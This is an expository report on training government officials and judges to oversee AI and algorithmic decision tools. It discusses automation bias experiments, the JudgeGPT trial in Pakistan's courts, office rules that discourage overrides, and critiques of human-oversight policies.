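An official who is right 80 percent of the time should be right in half of her disagreements with the weaker tool, but in only about one in six with the better one. Even a very successful course that raised her accuracy to 90 percent would leave her wrong in two out of three disagreements with the better tool, so overriding it every time they disagreed would make the results worse.

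In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) gave 160 lay people a face-matching aid that was right 95 percent of the time, and told them so. Participants scored 82.2 percent alone and 91.3 percent with the aid, so on average they would have done better to copy it. People who were more accurate alone also tended to be more accurate with the aid, but the correlation was modest (0.37). Three people who made no mistakes alone scored 92.5, 95 and 97.5 percent with the aid on a different set of faces.

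The official therefore needs to know which of her own judgements are reliable. Skill at the task may help with this too. In Kramer's experiment, when people were better at matching faces, their confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right. The slides on ears did not make people's confidence a better guide.

The formula treats all of an official's judgements as equally reliable, but a benefits file, unlike a face, may contain a document that settles the question. An official who finds a genuine letter showing that the second adult moved out should override the flag, however accurate the tool is. If she has only a feeling that the applicant is honest, she should probably follow the flag. Casework training can teach officials which documents are decisive and which only suggest an answer.

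Officials still need this skill even if they are asked to look at the case before they see the advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, let 80 lay people study each pair of faces first and call up the AI's answer only if they wanted it. They asked for it in about a quarter of cases. Their overall accuracy was no higher than when the answer was on the screen from the start. They did better without the advice when it would have been wrong, but missed its help when it would have been right. They also followed the advice more readily when they had asked for it.

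### Courses in weighing evidence

Some officials decide questions, such as which programme to fund, where there is no particular physical feature or document to check. For them, strengthening judgement might mean learning to weigh evidence in general. Three trials have tested courses that teach this to officials, but none involved an AI tool.

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen ran a randomised trial of training Pakistani policymakers in econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to separate causes from coincidences. Those who took the training became more responsive to evidence about what a policy causes. This trial is the most relevant of the three because an official judging a recommendation must do something similar, changing their mind in response to good evidence but not weak evidence.

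*Debiasing Policymakers* (2024), a much larger trial published by the Inter-American Development Bank, evaluated a course in behavioural economics, which covers the predictable mistakes people make under stress, fatigue or time pressure. About 25,000 people had enrolled. Those who had received the training scored 0.6 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test of problem-solving and decision tasks. If scores followed a normal curve, the average trained participant did better than about 73 percent of the untrained ones. That is a large effect for a course, but the test was a survey, and people who have just studied a list of common mistakes may recognise them more easily there than in a pile of applications.

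The evidence on judges is thinner. *Strengthening Judicial Independence*, by Kayani and Shah, reports on four hours of online economics training that about 180 Pakistani district judges attended in December 2025. A randomly chosen half took a multiple-choice test of "judicial rationality" before the training, and the rest took it afterwards. The training had a significant effect "in at least one of the estimated models", which is weak support because researchers who try several models have several chances of finding an effect. The trial did not examine rulings. Kayani and Shah still recommend such training for all of Pakistan's judicial academies, but they also call for the trial to be repeated under more controlled conditions.

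These trials make it plausible that a course can change how officials reason, at least on a test. They don't show that trained officials would catch more of an AI tool's errors. An economist's habits might even make an official defer too much to the tool, if she has learned to respect numbers and the tool gives her one.

One lesson from such courses, not to count the same evidence twice, should carry over to work with AI tools, which make that mistake easy. Suppose 20 in 100 similar applications deserve investigation, and an old record of a second adult is twice as common among those that do. The record raises the odds from 20:80 to 40:80, or a chance of about 33 percent. Smart Check then flags the application, and an employee takes the flag as further evidence, doubles the odds again and arrives at 50 percent. But if the flag rests entirely on the same record, it adds no new evidence, and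 the chance is still 33 percent. An official who asks what the recommendation is based on can avoid this error. She needs only a little reasoning about evidence and a little knowledge of the tool, each of which can be taught in less than a week.

### A casework course for a benefits office

The research on ears suggests a way to design a course for other kinds of work. An office could give its most accurate caseworkers, chosen by test rather than seniority, about 100 closed files without the tool's recommendations. For each file, they would rate how strongly each type of document counts for or against an investigation. The office would then calculate which ratings best predict the right answer, and ask newer staff which documents they usually rely on.

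Letters from landlords may settle most disputes about a second adult, while newer staff spend their time on bank statements. If so, the course should teach them that the letters are more useful for these disputes. It doesn't need to cover documents that everybody already reads correctly, and going through every form in the file at length would repeat the weakness of the courses in facial anatomy.

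The office should test the course by asking both trained and untrained staff to decide some files without the tool and others with it, including some with errors planted in the recommendation. If trained staff do better than untrained staff only on the files without the tool, they have learned the casework but still defer to the recommendation, and the next step is to have them practise on files where it is wrong. If they do no better on either set, the office has taught the wrong documents or taught them badly.

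## Teaching officials which tasks to give the tool

An official can avoid many of a chatbot's errors, without getting better at spotting them, by giving it only work she can check quickly. If it corrects the grammar of an order she has written, she can compare the two versions in a few minutes. But to properly check its answer on an unfamiliar point of law, she would have to do the legal research herself.

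A course can teach officials to sort their tasks in this way before they open the tool. This approach suits chatbots, because officials can choose whether to use them. An enforcement employee in Amsterdam couldn't decline a Smart Check flag, so with tools like that, only the agency can decide which cases the tool scores.

### Which answers are cheap to check

These invented figures show how much time a judge would save on four tasks:

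| Task | Minutes without the tool | Minutes to get an output | Minutes to check it fully | Saved with the check | Saved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar of her own order | 20 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Find a precedent, with a link to the text | 60 | 2 | 15 | 43 | 58 |
| Summarise a ten-page judgment | 25 | 1 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Answer a legal question without sources | 40 | 2 | 35 | 3 | 38 |

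A judge who checks everything gains almost nothing from using the tool for summaries or unsourced answers, so she is most tempted to skip the check on these tasks.

Some errors are also easier to find than others. When the tool edits her order, she should notice if it has changed "may" to "shall", because she knows what she meant. She can follow a link to see at once whether a precedent exists, and read it to see whether it supports her point, but she can't tell from the screen whether the tool missed a better one. She also can't tell from a summary what it left out.

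Keeping a task away from the tool helps only if the official does the task better alone. Suppose a judge asks the tool 40 legal questions, it answers 20 percent of them incorrectly, and she misses 70 percent of the wrong answers. On average, she accepts 5.6 wrong answers. If a course persuades her to research ten of the questions herself, and she gets one of those wrong, the total falls to 5.2. With a tool that gets only 5 percent wrong, the same advice would raise the total from 1.4 to about 2.

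Training on which answers take long to check will probably stay useful longer than training on which tasks the tool does badly, because checking time depends more on the task than on the tool.

### The trial in Pakistan's courts

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a trial of JudgeGPT, an AI assistant, with 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total.

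JudgeGPT is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, it searches 128,292 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes by keyword, adds the ten best-matching passages to the question, and writes an answer with footnotes. The judge can open a footnote to read the source, which makes it easy to check that a cited case exists.

The researchers divided the judges into three groups:

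- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and a targeted course on how to use it.
- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges got the general course alone.

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, five home assignments and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, saw examples of helpful and problematic answers, and learned to check citations against the source text. The course recommended editing and summarising as valuable, low-risk uses. It warned that open legal questions, which aren't tied to a particular law or precedent, are especially likely to produce invented answers.

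The general course also had six lectures, five assignments and a project. It covered legal search tools, machine learning and AI bias, but not how to use JudgeGPT. Comparing the two groups that had JudgeGPT should therefore show what the targeted lessons added. Few trials in this field allow such a comparison.

The table gives the main results, compared with judges who had no access to JudgeGPT unless it says otherwise.

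| Result | JudgeGPT and targeted course | JudgeGPT and general course | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logins | 56 | 10 | Familiarity |
| Extra prompts | 212 | 25 | Familiarity |
| Say they use generative AI at least weekly | +13 points | +6 points, not significant | Familiarity |
| Support for using AI at work, from 1 to 4 | +0.23 | +0.23 | Familiarity |
| Belief that an AI course raises productivity, from 1 to 4 | +0.15 | +0.07, not significant | Familiarity |
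| Tasks given to JudgeGPT | More editing and summarising, fewer open questions | The comparison group | Choice of task, which comes before decision behaviour |
| Cases resolved | +6.3% at median district exposure | No estimate | Output |
| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases | Slightly lower | No estimate | Output |
| Quality of written opinions | Somewhat higher | Unclear | Output |
| False citations or wrong law caught | Not measured | Not measured | Decision behaviour |

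### More use, but an uneven comparison

Some of the large gap in use has little to do with what judges learned. The targeted course's assignments required judges to use AI. Active users sent 76 prompts each in March 2024, when the first judges took the course, and 34 each in June. The first 487 judges also had the tool for about eleven months before anyone in the general course got it.

A fairer comparison counts from the week each judge got access. After 40 weeks, judges from the targeted course had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts, while those from the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50.

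The groups were also less comparable than one would expect in a randomised trial. According to the registered design, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the researchers put all of the first 979 judges to sign up in the targeted group, randomly choosing 487 to take the course straight away and scheduling the other 492 for September 2024. Only the 580 judges who signed up later could be assigned to any of the three groups.

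The early volunteers differed from the later ones before any training. They rated their legal research skills at about 6.7 out of 10, compared with about 6.2 for the later volunteers, and used online legal resources more. Statistical adjustment may not remove all such differences.

The cleanest comparison is therefore among the 580 later volunteers. Mehmood and colleagues report it for the survey questions but not for logins. On the survey, the targeted course had almost no advantage over the general one. Compared with judges without JudgeGPT, the share who said they used generative AI at least weekly was 7.7 percentage points higher after the targeted course and 6.8 points higher after the general one, and either difference could be due to chance. The gap in logins, 56 against 10, is so wide that some of it is probably real, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of nine hours of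 lectures.

Support for AI rose equally after both courses, so having the tool probably mattered more than the lessons. Use of the tool also fell over time, and only 234 of 1,531 registered users logged in during May 2026, though some of the others may have switched to different chatbots.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

A language model sorted the judges' conversations by task. These are the average shares for the 805 judges in the analysis:

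| Task | Share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| Open legal questions | 40% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes or precedents | 12% |
| Advice on how to decide a case | 8% |
| Summarising a document or answering questions about it | 4% |
| Translation, critique, personal use and other | 5% |

Judges from the targeted course used JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarising, and less for open legal questions, than judges from the general course. This is the trial's best evidence that the lessons changed a habit, because the difference matches what the course taught and comes from the judges' prompts rather than their survey answers. If the prompts reflect their casework, the change counts as behaviour at work on Kirkpatrick's levels.

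Some of the change may instead reflect homework, since judges practised summarising and drafting for the course, and Mehmood and colleagues don't mention removing those conversations from the analysis. The change was also far from complete. Open legal questions, which judges in the targeted course had learned not to give the tool, still accounted for 40 percent of the average judge's conversations, even though judges from that course must make up most of the 805.

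The advice on summarising also carries a risk. *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article, quotes a judge in the trial who now asks JudgeGPT to "give me the crux" instead of reading ten pages of a precedent. A language model may well invent less when it is given the document, but this judge saves time by skipping the text that would reveal a bad summary. A course about checking should teach judges to use summaries to decide what to read, and to read any passage that a ruling depends on.

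### How much reasoning judges handed over

The language model also sorted conversations by what the judge wanted from JudgeGPT. On average, judges sought general information about the law in 55 percent of their conversations. In 17 percent, they specified the result and asked JudgeGPT to produce or edit the text. In 18 percent, they handed over a substantive task, such as deciding the case, supplying the reasons or writing the opinion, with little guidance beyond the facts.

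One judge asked whether an accused person was entitled to bail in a smuggling case. In another prompt, a judge described two brothers' dispute over a business and asked "what should be the fate of case?" If 18 percent of the 135,021 conversations JudgeGPT logged up to May 2026 were like these, judges handed over substantive work about 24,000 times.

*Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* reports that training lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation. Its discussion more cautiously suggests that, after the targeted course, judges more often made the decision themselves and asked JudgeGPT to carry it out.

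Even that finding depends on a loosely defined category. The instructions for sorting conversations give "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order." as an example of a request where the judge has completed all the intellectual work. But an acquittal needs reasons, and here JudgeGPT would have to supply them. An increase in such requests could mean that judges still decided the verdicts themselves but left the reasoning to JudgeGPT.

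The language model that sorted the conversations was given only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's answers, so the results can't show whether an answer was right, whether the judge opened a footnote, or what the judge did next. For example, a judge who asked who should win may have already decided and wanted a second opinion, while one who asked only for a tidy order may have signed it without reading it.

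### The rise in resolved cases

The trial's best-known result is that courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases. David Autor, an economist at MIT, told IEEE Spectrum that he found the figure credible and expected it to grow as more judges use the tool.

Pakistan publishes these numbers by district and not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated what share of each district's judges belonged to the first group, which took the targeted course in March 2024. They then tested whether resolved cases rose more in 2024 in districts with a larger share. They estimate that going from no such judges to a district full of them would add 9,239 cases a year. In the median district the share was about 20 percent, which gives

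0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 extra cases a year

or 6.3 percent of the average district's 29,200.

This estimate can't separate the effect of the course from that of the tool, because every judge it includes received both. JudgeGPT alone could have produced the whole increase. Nobody had JudgeGPT with only the general course until February 2025, which is after the analysis's court records end. The estimate also covers only one year, which ended about nine months after the first course.

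The size of the effect is also doubtful. It implies that each judge with the tool and the course resolved 38.5 more cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. But registered users averaged only about ten conversations a month with JudgeGPT from March to August 2024, so each conversation would have had to lead to almost four extra resolved cases. That is hard to believe, even though a judge can reuse a good template many times.

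One possible explanation is that the researchers randomised volunteers rather than districts. A district could have a large share of its judges in the first group because many had volunteered, and courts with many eager judges may have been speeding up anyway. The researchers found no significant differences between districts beforehand in caseload or number of judges, but they didn't adjust for how many judges volunteered. Other things were also changing, as the number of cases resolved nationally rose by half in 2024, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million.

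The data may also contain an error. In the paper's summary statistics, the share of judges who took the targeted course averages 1.68 and reaches 48, but a share can't exceed 1. If those values went into the main calculation, a few districts could have dominated the result. The estimate does stay positive when the researchers leave out any single region, and when they replace the share with the number of judges who took the course, though the second estimate is less precise.

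An agency should be equally careful with the claim that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent. That calculation assumes that eight judges with the tool can replace ten without it, which follows from the same 38.5 extra cases. It also leaves out the cost of the staff who built, maintained and supported the tool. The trial recorded no court saving money by employing fewer judges.

### Appeals and written opinions

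Faster work could be careless, so the researchers looked at appeals. At median exposure, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 percent. This is some evidence that quality did not collapse, but it covers only appeals within the trial-court system. High Court reversals would be better evidence of legal errors, but they can take years. Litigants also can't appeal against mistakes they don't notice.

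The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted through their courses. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course, without being told which came first. It chose the later opinion in 59 percent of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and the targeted course, and in 42 percent for judges without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated 90 pairs agreed with GPT-5-mini 71 percent of the time and with each other 73 percent.

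This comparison covers only 259 judges, and the evidence for an improvement is weak. Judges may have chosen which opinions to submit, and a language model may be biased toward prose polished by another language model. The estimated improvement was larger for judges from the general course, though far less certain, so the result gives no reason to prefer the targeted course. It also doesn't support a warning in the paper's ethics appendix that access without targeted training may make opinions worse.

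### False citations and a missing warning

Good decision-making by a judge using JudgeGPT would include keeping sound citations and rejecting false ones. According to Nukta's *Use of AI in courts*, the Supreme Court of Pakistan recommended that judges take a "trust-but-verify" approach, warned of automation bias and cited a study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 58 percent of legal outputs.

None of the trial's measures shows whether judges verified anything. The researchers used references to statutes and precedents to count the legal arguments in each opinion, so an invented precedent would have raised the count. The lawyers rated clarity, conciseness, presentation of facts and legal reasoning, which they could have done without looking up any cases. IEEE Spectrum notes that the researchers also don't report how often JudgeGPT hallucinated.

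Elliott Ash, who gave the lectures and co-wrote the paper, argues that the way to fix hallucinations is to let the model search for sources and verify them. That should reduce invented cases. But a chatbot can still cite a real case for a point it doesn't support, and a judge will notice only if she reads the cited passage.

The trial could have provided evidence on a cheaper remedy, a warning in the tool itself. *Courts of Tomorrow*, the design registered in October 2024, specified that judges with JudgeGPT and the general course would see a warning about hallucinations. The 2026 paper doesn't mention this warning, so readers can't tell whether judges saw it or whether it had any effect. If they did see it, it may have discouraged them from using JudgeGPT, and part of the gap in use between the two courses would then be due to the warning, not to the lessons missing from the general course.

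The courses could have included a test of citation checking. Each judge could receive 30 short research notes with linked sources. Of these notes, 24 would be sound, two would cite cases that don't exist, two would cite real cases in which the court decided the opposite, and two would rely on repealed laws. The judge would accept or reject each note, and the software would record which sources she opened.

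The three kinds of error would show how thoroughly a judge had checked. She could spot a missing case by opening the link, but she would have to read some of a case to see that it decided the opposite. To catch a repealed law, she would have to look beyond the source JudgeGPT provides. Even the smallest group in the trial, with 180 judges, would probably have been large enough for this test.

Testing whether judges choose the right tasks for JudgeGPT requires a different exercise. Judges from both courses could receive the same tasks, such as an order to edit, a judgment to summarise and an open legal question, and decide when to use the tool. Examiners who don't know which course a judge took would count the errors in all the finished work, including the parts done without it. That would show whether judges who avoid the tool on hard-to-check questions find better answers elsewhere.

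Any court that copies the course should first run this exercise with its current tool. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* points out that GPT-4 is an older kind of model and that newer ones hallucinate less. Some questions that judges were right not to ask JudgeGPT in 2024 may now be safer to ask, especially if the answer comes with a passage they can read in a minute.

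## Keeping trained habits under caseload and office rules

A good course teaches an enforcement employee that a flag about a second adult may be based on an old address record, and that she should look for a letter in the file. Back at her desk, she has four minutes for the case, no access to scanned letters, and a form to fill in if she dismisses the flag. As a result, she may follow a flag she would have rejected in the classroom.

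### How much checking a caseload allows

Suppose following a flag without opening the file takes 3 minutes, checking the file takes 12, and each override needs a written explanation that takes 10 more. The tool is wrong in 20 percent of cases, and the official catches every error in the files she opens. A checked case then takes 14 minutes on average. In a 450-minute day with N cases, she can check

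(450 − 3N) / 11

of them, or all of them if the result is greater than N.

| Cases a day | Files checked | Wrong recommendations | Followed unread | Followed unread if overrides need no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 24.5 | 12 | 7.1 | 6 |

At 60 cases a day, an official with perfect judgement still follows more than half of the wrong recommendations. Removing the paperwork prevents about one of these errors, while halving the caseload prevents all of them.

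Training can help if it teaches the official which files to open. Suppose she can identify the 20 most doubtful flags, which include 9 of the 12 wrong ones. She can check those 20, explain 9 overrides and follow the other 40 flags in exactly 450 minutes, and she follows only 3 wrong recommendations. If a course told her to check every file, she wouldn't have time to do it.

Extra time doesn't help an official who can't see the evidence. The Allegheny call screeners could catch wrong scores partly because they still had access to the county's records. Before a course starts, the commissioner should check that staff can open every type of document in the practice files from their own desks.

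### Paperwork, blame and silence

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies a set of rules to migrants' records and recommends the next immigration action for officials to consider. Recommendations can concern bail conditions and deportation. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that the tool saves staff from searching for the next action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests. The documents indicate that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

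Privacy International complained to the regulator about these "design nudges" in August 2025, and *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still lists IPIC among the tools that the immigration system is testing or using. The documents describe office rules, not decisions, so they don't show how many wrong recommendations officials accepted. Swedish caseworkers made results worse on average when they overrode their algorithm, so an office like theirs might gain from fewer overrides. But the Home Office rule discourages good and bad overrides alike. Asking for one line in every case, naming the document that supports the decision, would be fairer.

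Blame can have the same effect as paperwork. If *p* is the official's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, and she wants only to avoid blame, she will override it when

p > blame for a wrong override / (blame for a wrong override + blame for wrongly following)

If an official is blamed equally for wrongly overriding a recommendation and for wrongly following one, she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, she has to be more than 80 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong before she overrides it, so she follows some recommendations that she believes are probably wrong.

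Something like this may have happened in Poland, where job centres began using a computer questionnaire in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, probably partly because they lacked time and feared their supervisors' reaction. A short questionnaire is unlikely to have placed 99 people in 100 correctly, though a low override rate alone doesn't prove over-reliance.

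A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when they decided on bail. The economist Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that judges released slightly more defendants at first but gradually went back to their old habits. Blame and missing feedback may both have contributed, since a judge may read in the newspaper about a crime committed by a defendant she released but cannot learn whether a defendant she detained would have stayed out of trouble. The judges may also have decided that the scores were not very useful. An evaluator who had measured only the first few months would have overestimated the lasting effect.

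### When evaluators can see who follows the tool

An experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) suggests that letting managers see how often each official follows the tool can do harm, though managers who worry about over-reliance may want this information. Almog hired 450 American freelancers to sort blurred pictures into 16 categories. They chose an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI they knew was right 85 percent of the time, and could then switch to it. A personnel specialist later scored them, and a better score raised their chance of another job at double the pay.

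A randomly chosen third of the workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy. The rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Switched, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

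The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. The watched workers did not get better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Their loss was about what Almog calculated for workers who rejected extra recommendations at random.

Everyone knew that the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate a worker would be in the same task. Half of the workers whose switching was visible also learned that the specialist had heard about their strong records. This reassurance made no difference, and some workers said it had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

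Their fear was reasonable. When Almog asked rehired workers to score other people's results, they added about 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on the AI, although they stood to earn more by picking accurate partners. In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85 percent sure of her own. With a penalty of 0.36, the threshold falls to 0.85 − 0.36 = 0.49, so she would keep any answer she was at least 49 percent sure of.

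The participants were freelancers doing a half-hour job, and the AI was more accurate than any of them alone. The same visibility might help in an office where staff defer to a weak tool. But a manager who wants better decisions should look at officials' results on files with known answers rather than at each official's override rate, because tracking that rate gives staff a reason to override for show.

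### Drills and judgement in missile crews

The US Army's experience with the Patriot air-defence system shows how an organisation can train people thoroughly in the wrong habit. In its automatic mode, Patriot identifies a target and fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of contact with the system, writes in *Patriot Wars* that after its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to trust the automatic mode, gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

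During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The Army's inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews qualified by completing set procedures correctly, which measures something like tool familiarity. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system could not fire without a person's approval, and the operator approved a shot at a wrongly identified target.

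The system shot down the F-18 even though commanders had added a safeguard. After the Tornado incident, they kept launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the units were in automatic mode, so the order made the system fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

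*Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that Hawley's research team asked the Army to raise crews' "expertise", and chose that word over "training" because it wanted crews to get beyond drills and think critically. Hawley recommends practice on "tough cases" that stretch trainees' understanding of the system. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and now teaches crews how to question the system's identifications. But it hardly lengthened the training, and it still moves people to other posts before they become proficient. In later tests, crews made similar mistakes when events departed from the script. A benefits office that rotates its staff every year would have the same difficulty, however good its course.

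The Navy's Aegis system can also fire automatically, but Kahn and colleagues say the Navy prefers human decisions. Several sailors work on identifying each contact, and a training manual warns them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. In the terms used for benefits officials, the crew's error was closer to under-reliance.

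Kahn and colleagues conclude that even people trained to be sceptical can misread a system under stress. But the manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. A handful of incidents in different wars also can't establish which service trains better. The incidents do show that an organisation can push its staff towards either mistake, and that reprimanding the person at the console doesn't remove that pressure.

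### Changing the work itself

Instead of paying for another course, an agency could pay to change how officials work. The simplest change is to have them decide before they see the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021, along with making people wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's answer did, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped other people.

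Having officials decide before they see the AI's recommendation takes time and can turn over-reliance into under-reliance. Almog's workers all answered first, and even when their switching was hidden, they reached 79 percent accuracy, compared with the 85 percent they would have reached by always accepting the AI's answer. The child-welfare teams in Douglas County also decided first, then explained away scores that disagreed with them. An agency should therefore use this method where a review of files has found over-reliance and where officials have evidence that the tool lacks.

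Another option is to hold people accountable for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people in a flight simulation made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. In Kupfer's personnel experiment, telling people that they were legally responsible had no measurable effect. Almog's workers also had to answer for their accuracy, but their accuracy fell once they had to answer for using the AI as well. The effect of accountability seems to depend a great deal on what people expect to have to justify.

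Accountability might also reduce selective adherence. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a follow-up to their Dutch experiments that makes some randomly chosen participants accountable before they decide. Their conference abstract gives no results, so an agency shouldn't count on accountability to correct bias against minority claimants.

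The best test of a change to the screen comes from Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the Pakistani trials of AI-trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a coloured signal for each case.

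According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the colour of the signal. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100 percent, and orange otherwise. For example, if the usual accuracy were 90 percent, ratings of 95, 85 and 75 would average 85 and produce a red signal.

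Physicians who saw the signals scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, they must have added about 15 points on the three with flawed advice. But the green and orange signals could also have encouraged physicians to accept sound advice, and the abstract doesn't separate the two effects. The trial also can't show whether the accuracy figure or the colours produced the improvement.

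Every participant had at least ten hours of earlier training, so the result shows that a prompt can add to training, but not that it can replace it. The signals may also work less well outside the trial. Researchers wrote the trial's errors into the advice, and other models may detect these more easily than the mistakes that language models tend to share. An error that all three models miss would get a green light.

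None of these experiments compared a course with a change to the work. An agency could do so by splitting officials into four groups, where one gets the course, one gets the new procedure, one gets both and one gets neither. It would then learn whether the course works only once the procedure has changed, but answering that reliably takes about four times as many officials as testing the course alone.

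### Ben Green's case against human oversight

All these remedies assume that officials can oversee a tool if their employer supports them properly. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that they can. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined from around the world, 20 restrict decisions made without any human involvement, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful".

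1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. That protects the public only if the person can tell when the algorithm is wrong and correct it.
3. Most research finds that people can't do this reliably. They tend to override the wrong recommendations, explanations don't help, and automation bias persists after training.
4. The task is unreasonable in itself. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.
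5. Oversight policies therefore make flawed tools look safe, and move the blame for their errors from agency leaders and suppliers to frontline staff.
6. Agencies should instead have to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

The third premise is too strong if it means that nothing helps. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny screeners overrode many errors and that better oversight is an open empirical question. The research Green cites shows only that training doesn't eliminate automation bias. The Berlin students who had encountered an early error followed the final wrong diagnosis far less often than the others. But the Swedish caseworkers and the American judges, who mostly did worse than their algorithms when they departed from them, support Green's view of what usually happens without such practice.

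One reply to the fourth premise is that an overseer doesn't have to predict better than the tool if she has evidence it lacks, such as the letter about the second adult. Green's point does hold where the official has only the tool's score and the same database fields it used. A course in oversight probably can't do much in those jobs.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues more broadly that oversight works when the overseer can change the outcome, knows when and how to do so, is in control of her own actions, and wants to prevent the harm. A course mainly supplies the knowledge, and the employer has to provide the power to override and enough time and rest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers' motivation has to last, and requiring a form for every override does little to sustain it. On this view, many oversight failures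 happen because one of these conditions is missing, and an agency can find out which.

The fifth premise is harder to answer. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the police chief and the software suppliers blamed the investigators. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system, with oversight shared among people at several levels, which would leave leaders with their share of responsibility. Leaders may not accept that share, and the law may not make them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the EU's focus on suppliers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

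Green also identifies a problem with the guidance on "meaningful" review. Some regulators warn that an algorithm's decisions may count as fully automated if officials agree with it too often. An agency could respond by encouraging more overrides, which would improve its legal position but, if the tool is good, worsen its decisions. Almog's workers did something similar when they knew that someone was counting.

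Green's argument succeeds against laws that treat the presence of a person as a safeguard. It is weaker against a course that has been shown to work in a particular office, and Green's own proposal requires that kind of evidence. To prove its oversight works before adopting a tool, an agency would need to test its officials on files with planted errors.

### A follow-up schedule

The following schedule is for an office of 40 officials who have taken a course with practice cases. No study has established the best intervals, so the intervals below are starting points.

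| When | What happens | Minutes per official |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Three closed files appear in the normal queue, on average one of them with a wrong recommendation, and the official learns the right answer straight afterwards | 10 |
| Every three months | The official sees an independent reviewer's answers to five of her recent cases | 20 |
| Every six months | Test on 30 new files, six with wrong recommendations | 60 |
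| Before a model change | The agency runs the new version on stored files and tells staff which errors have gone and which are new | 15 |
| Within a month after it | Test on 15 files that reflect the change | 30 |

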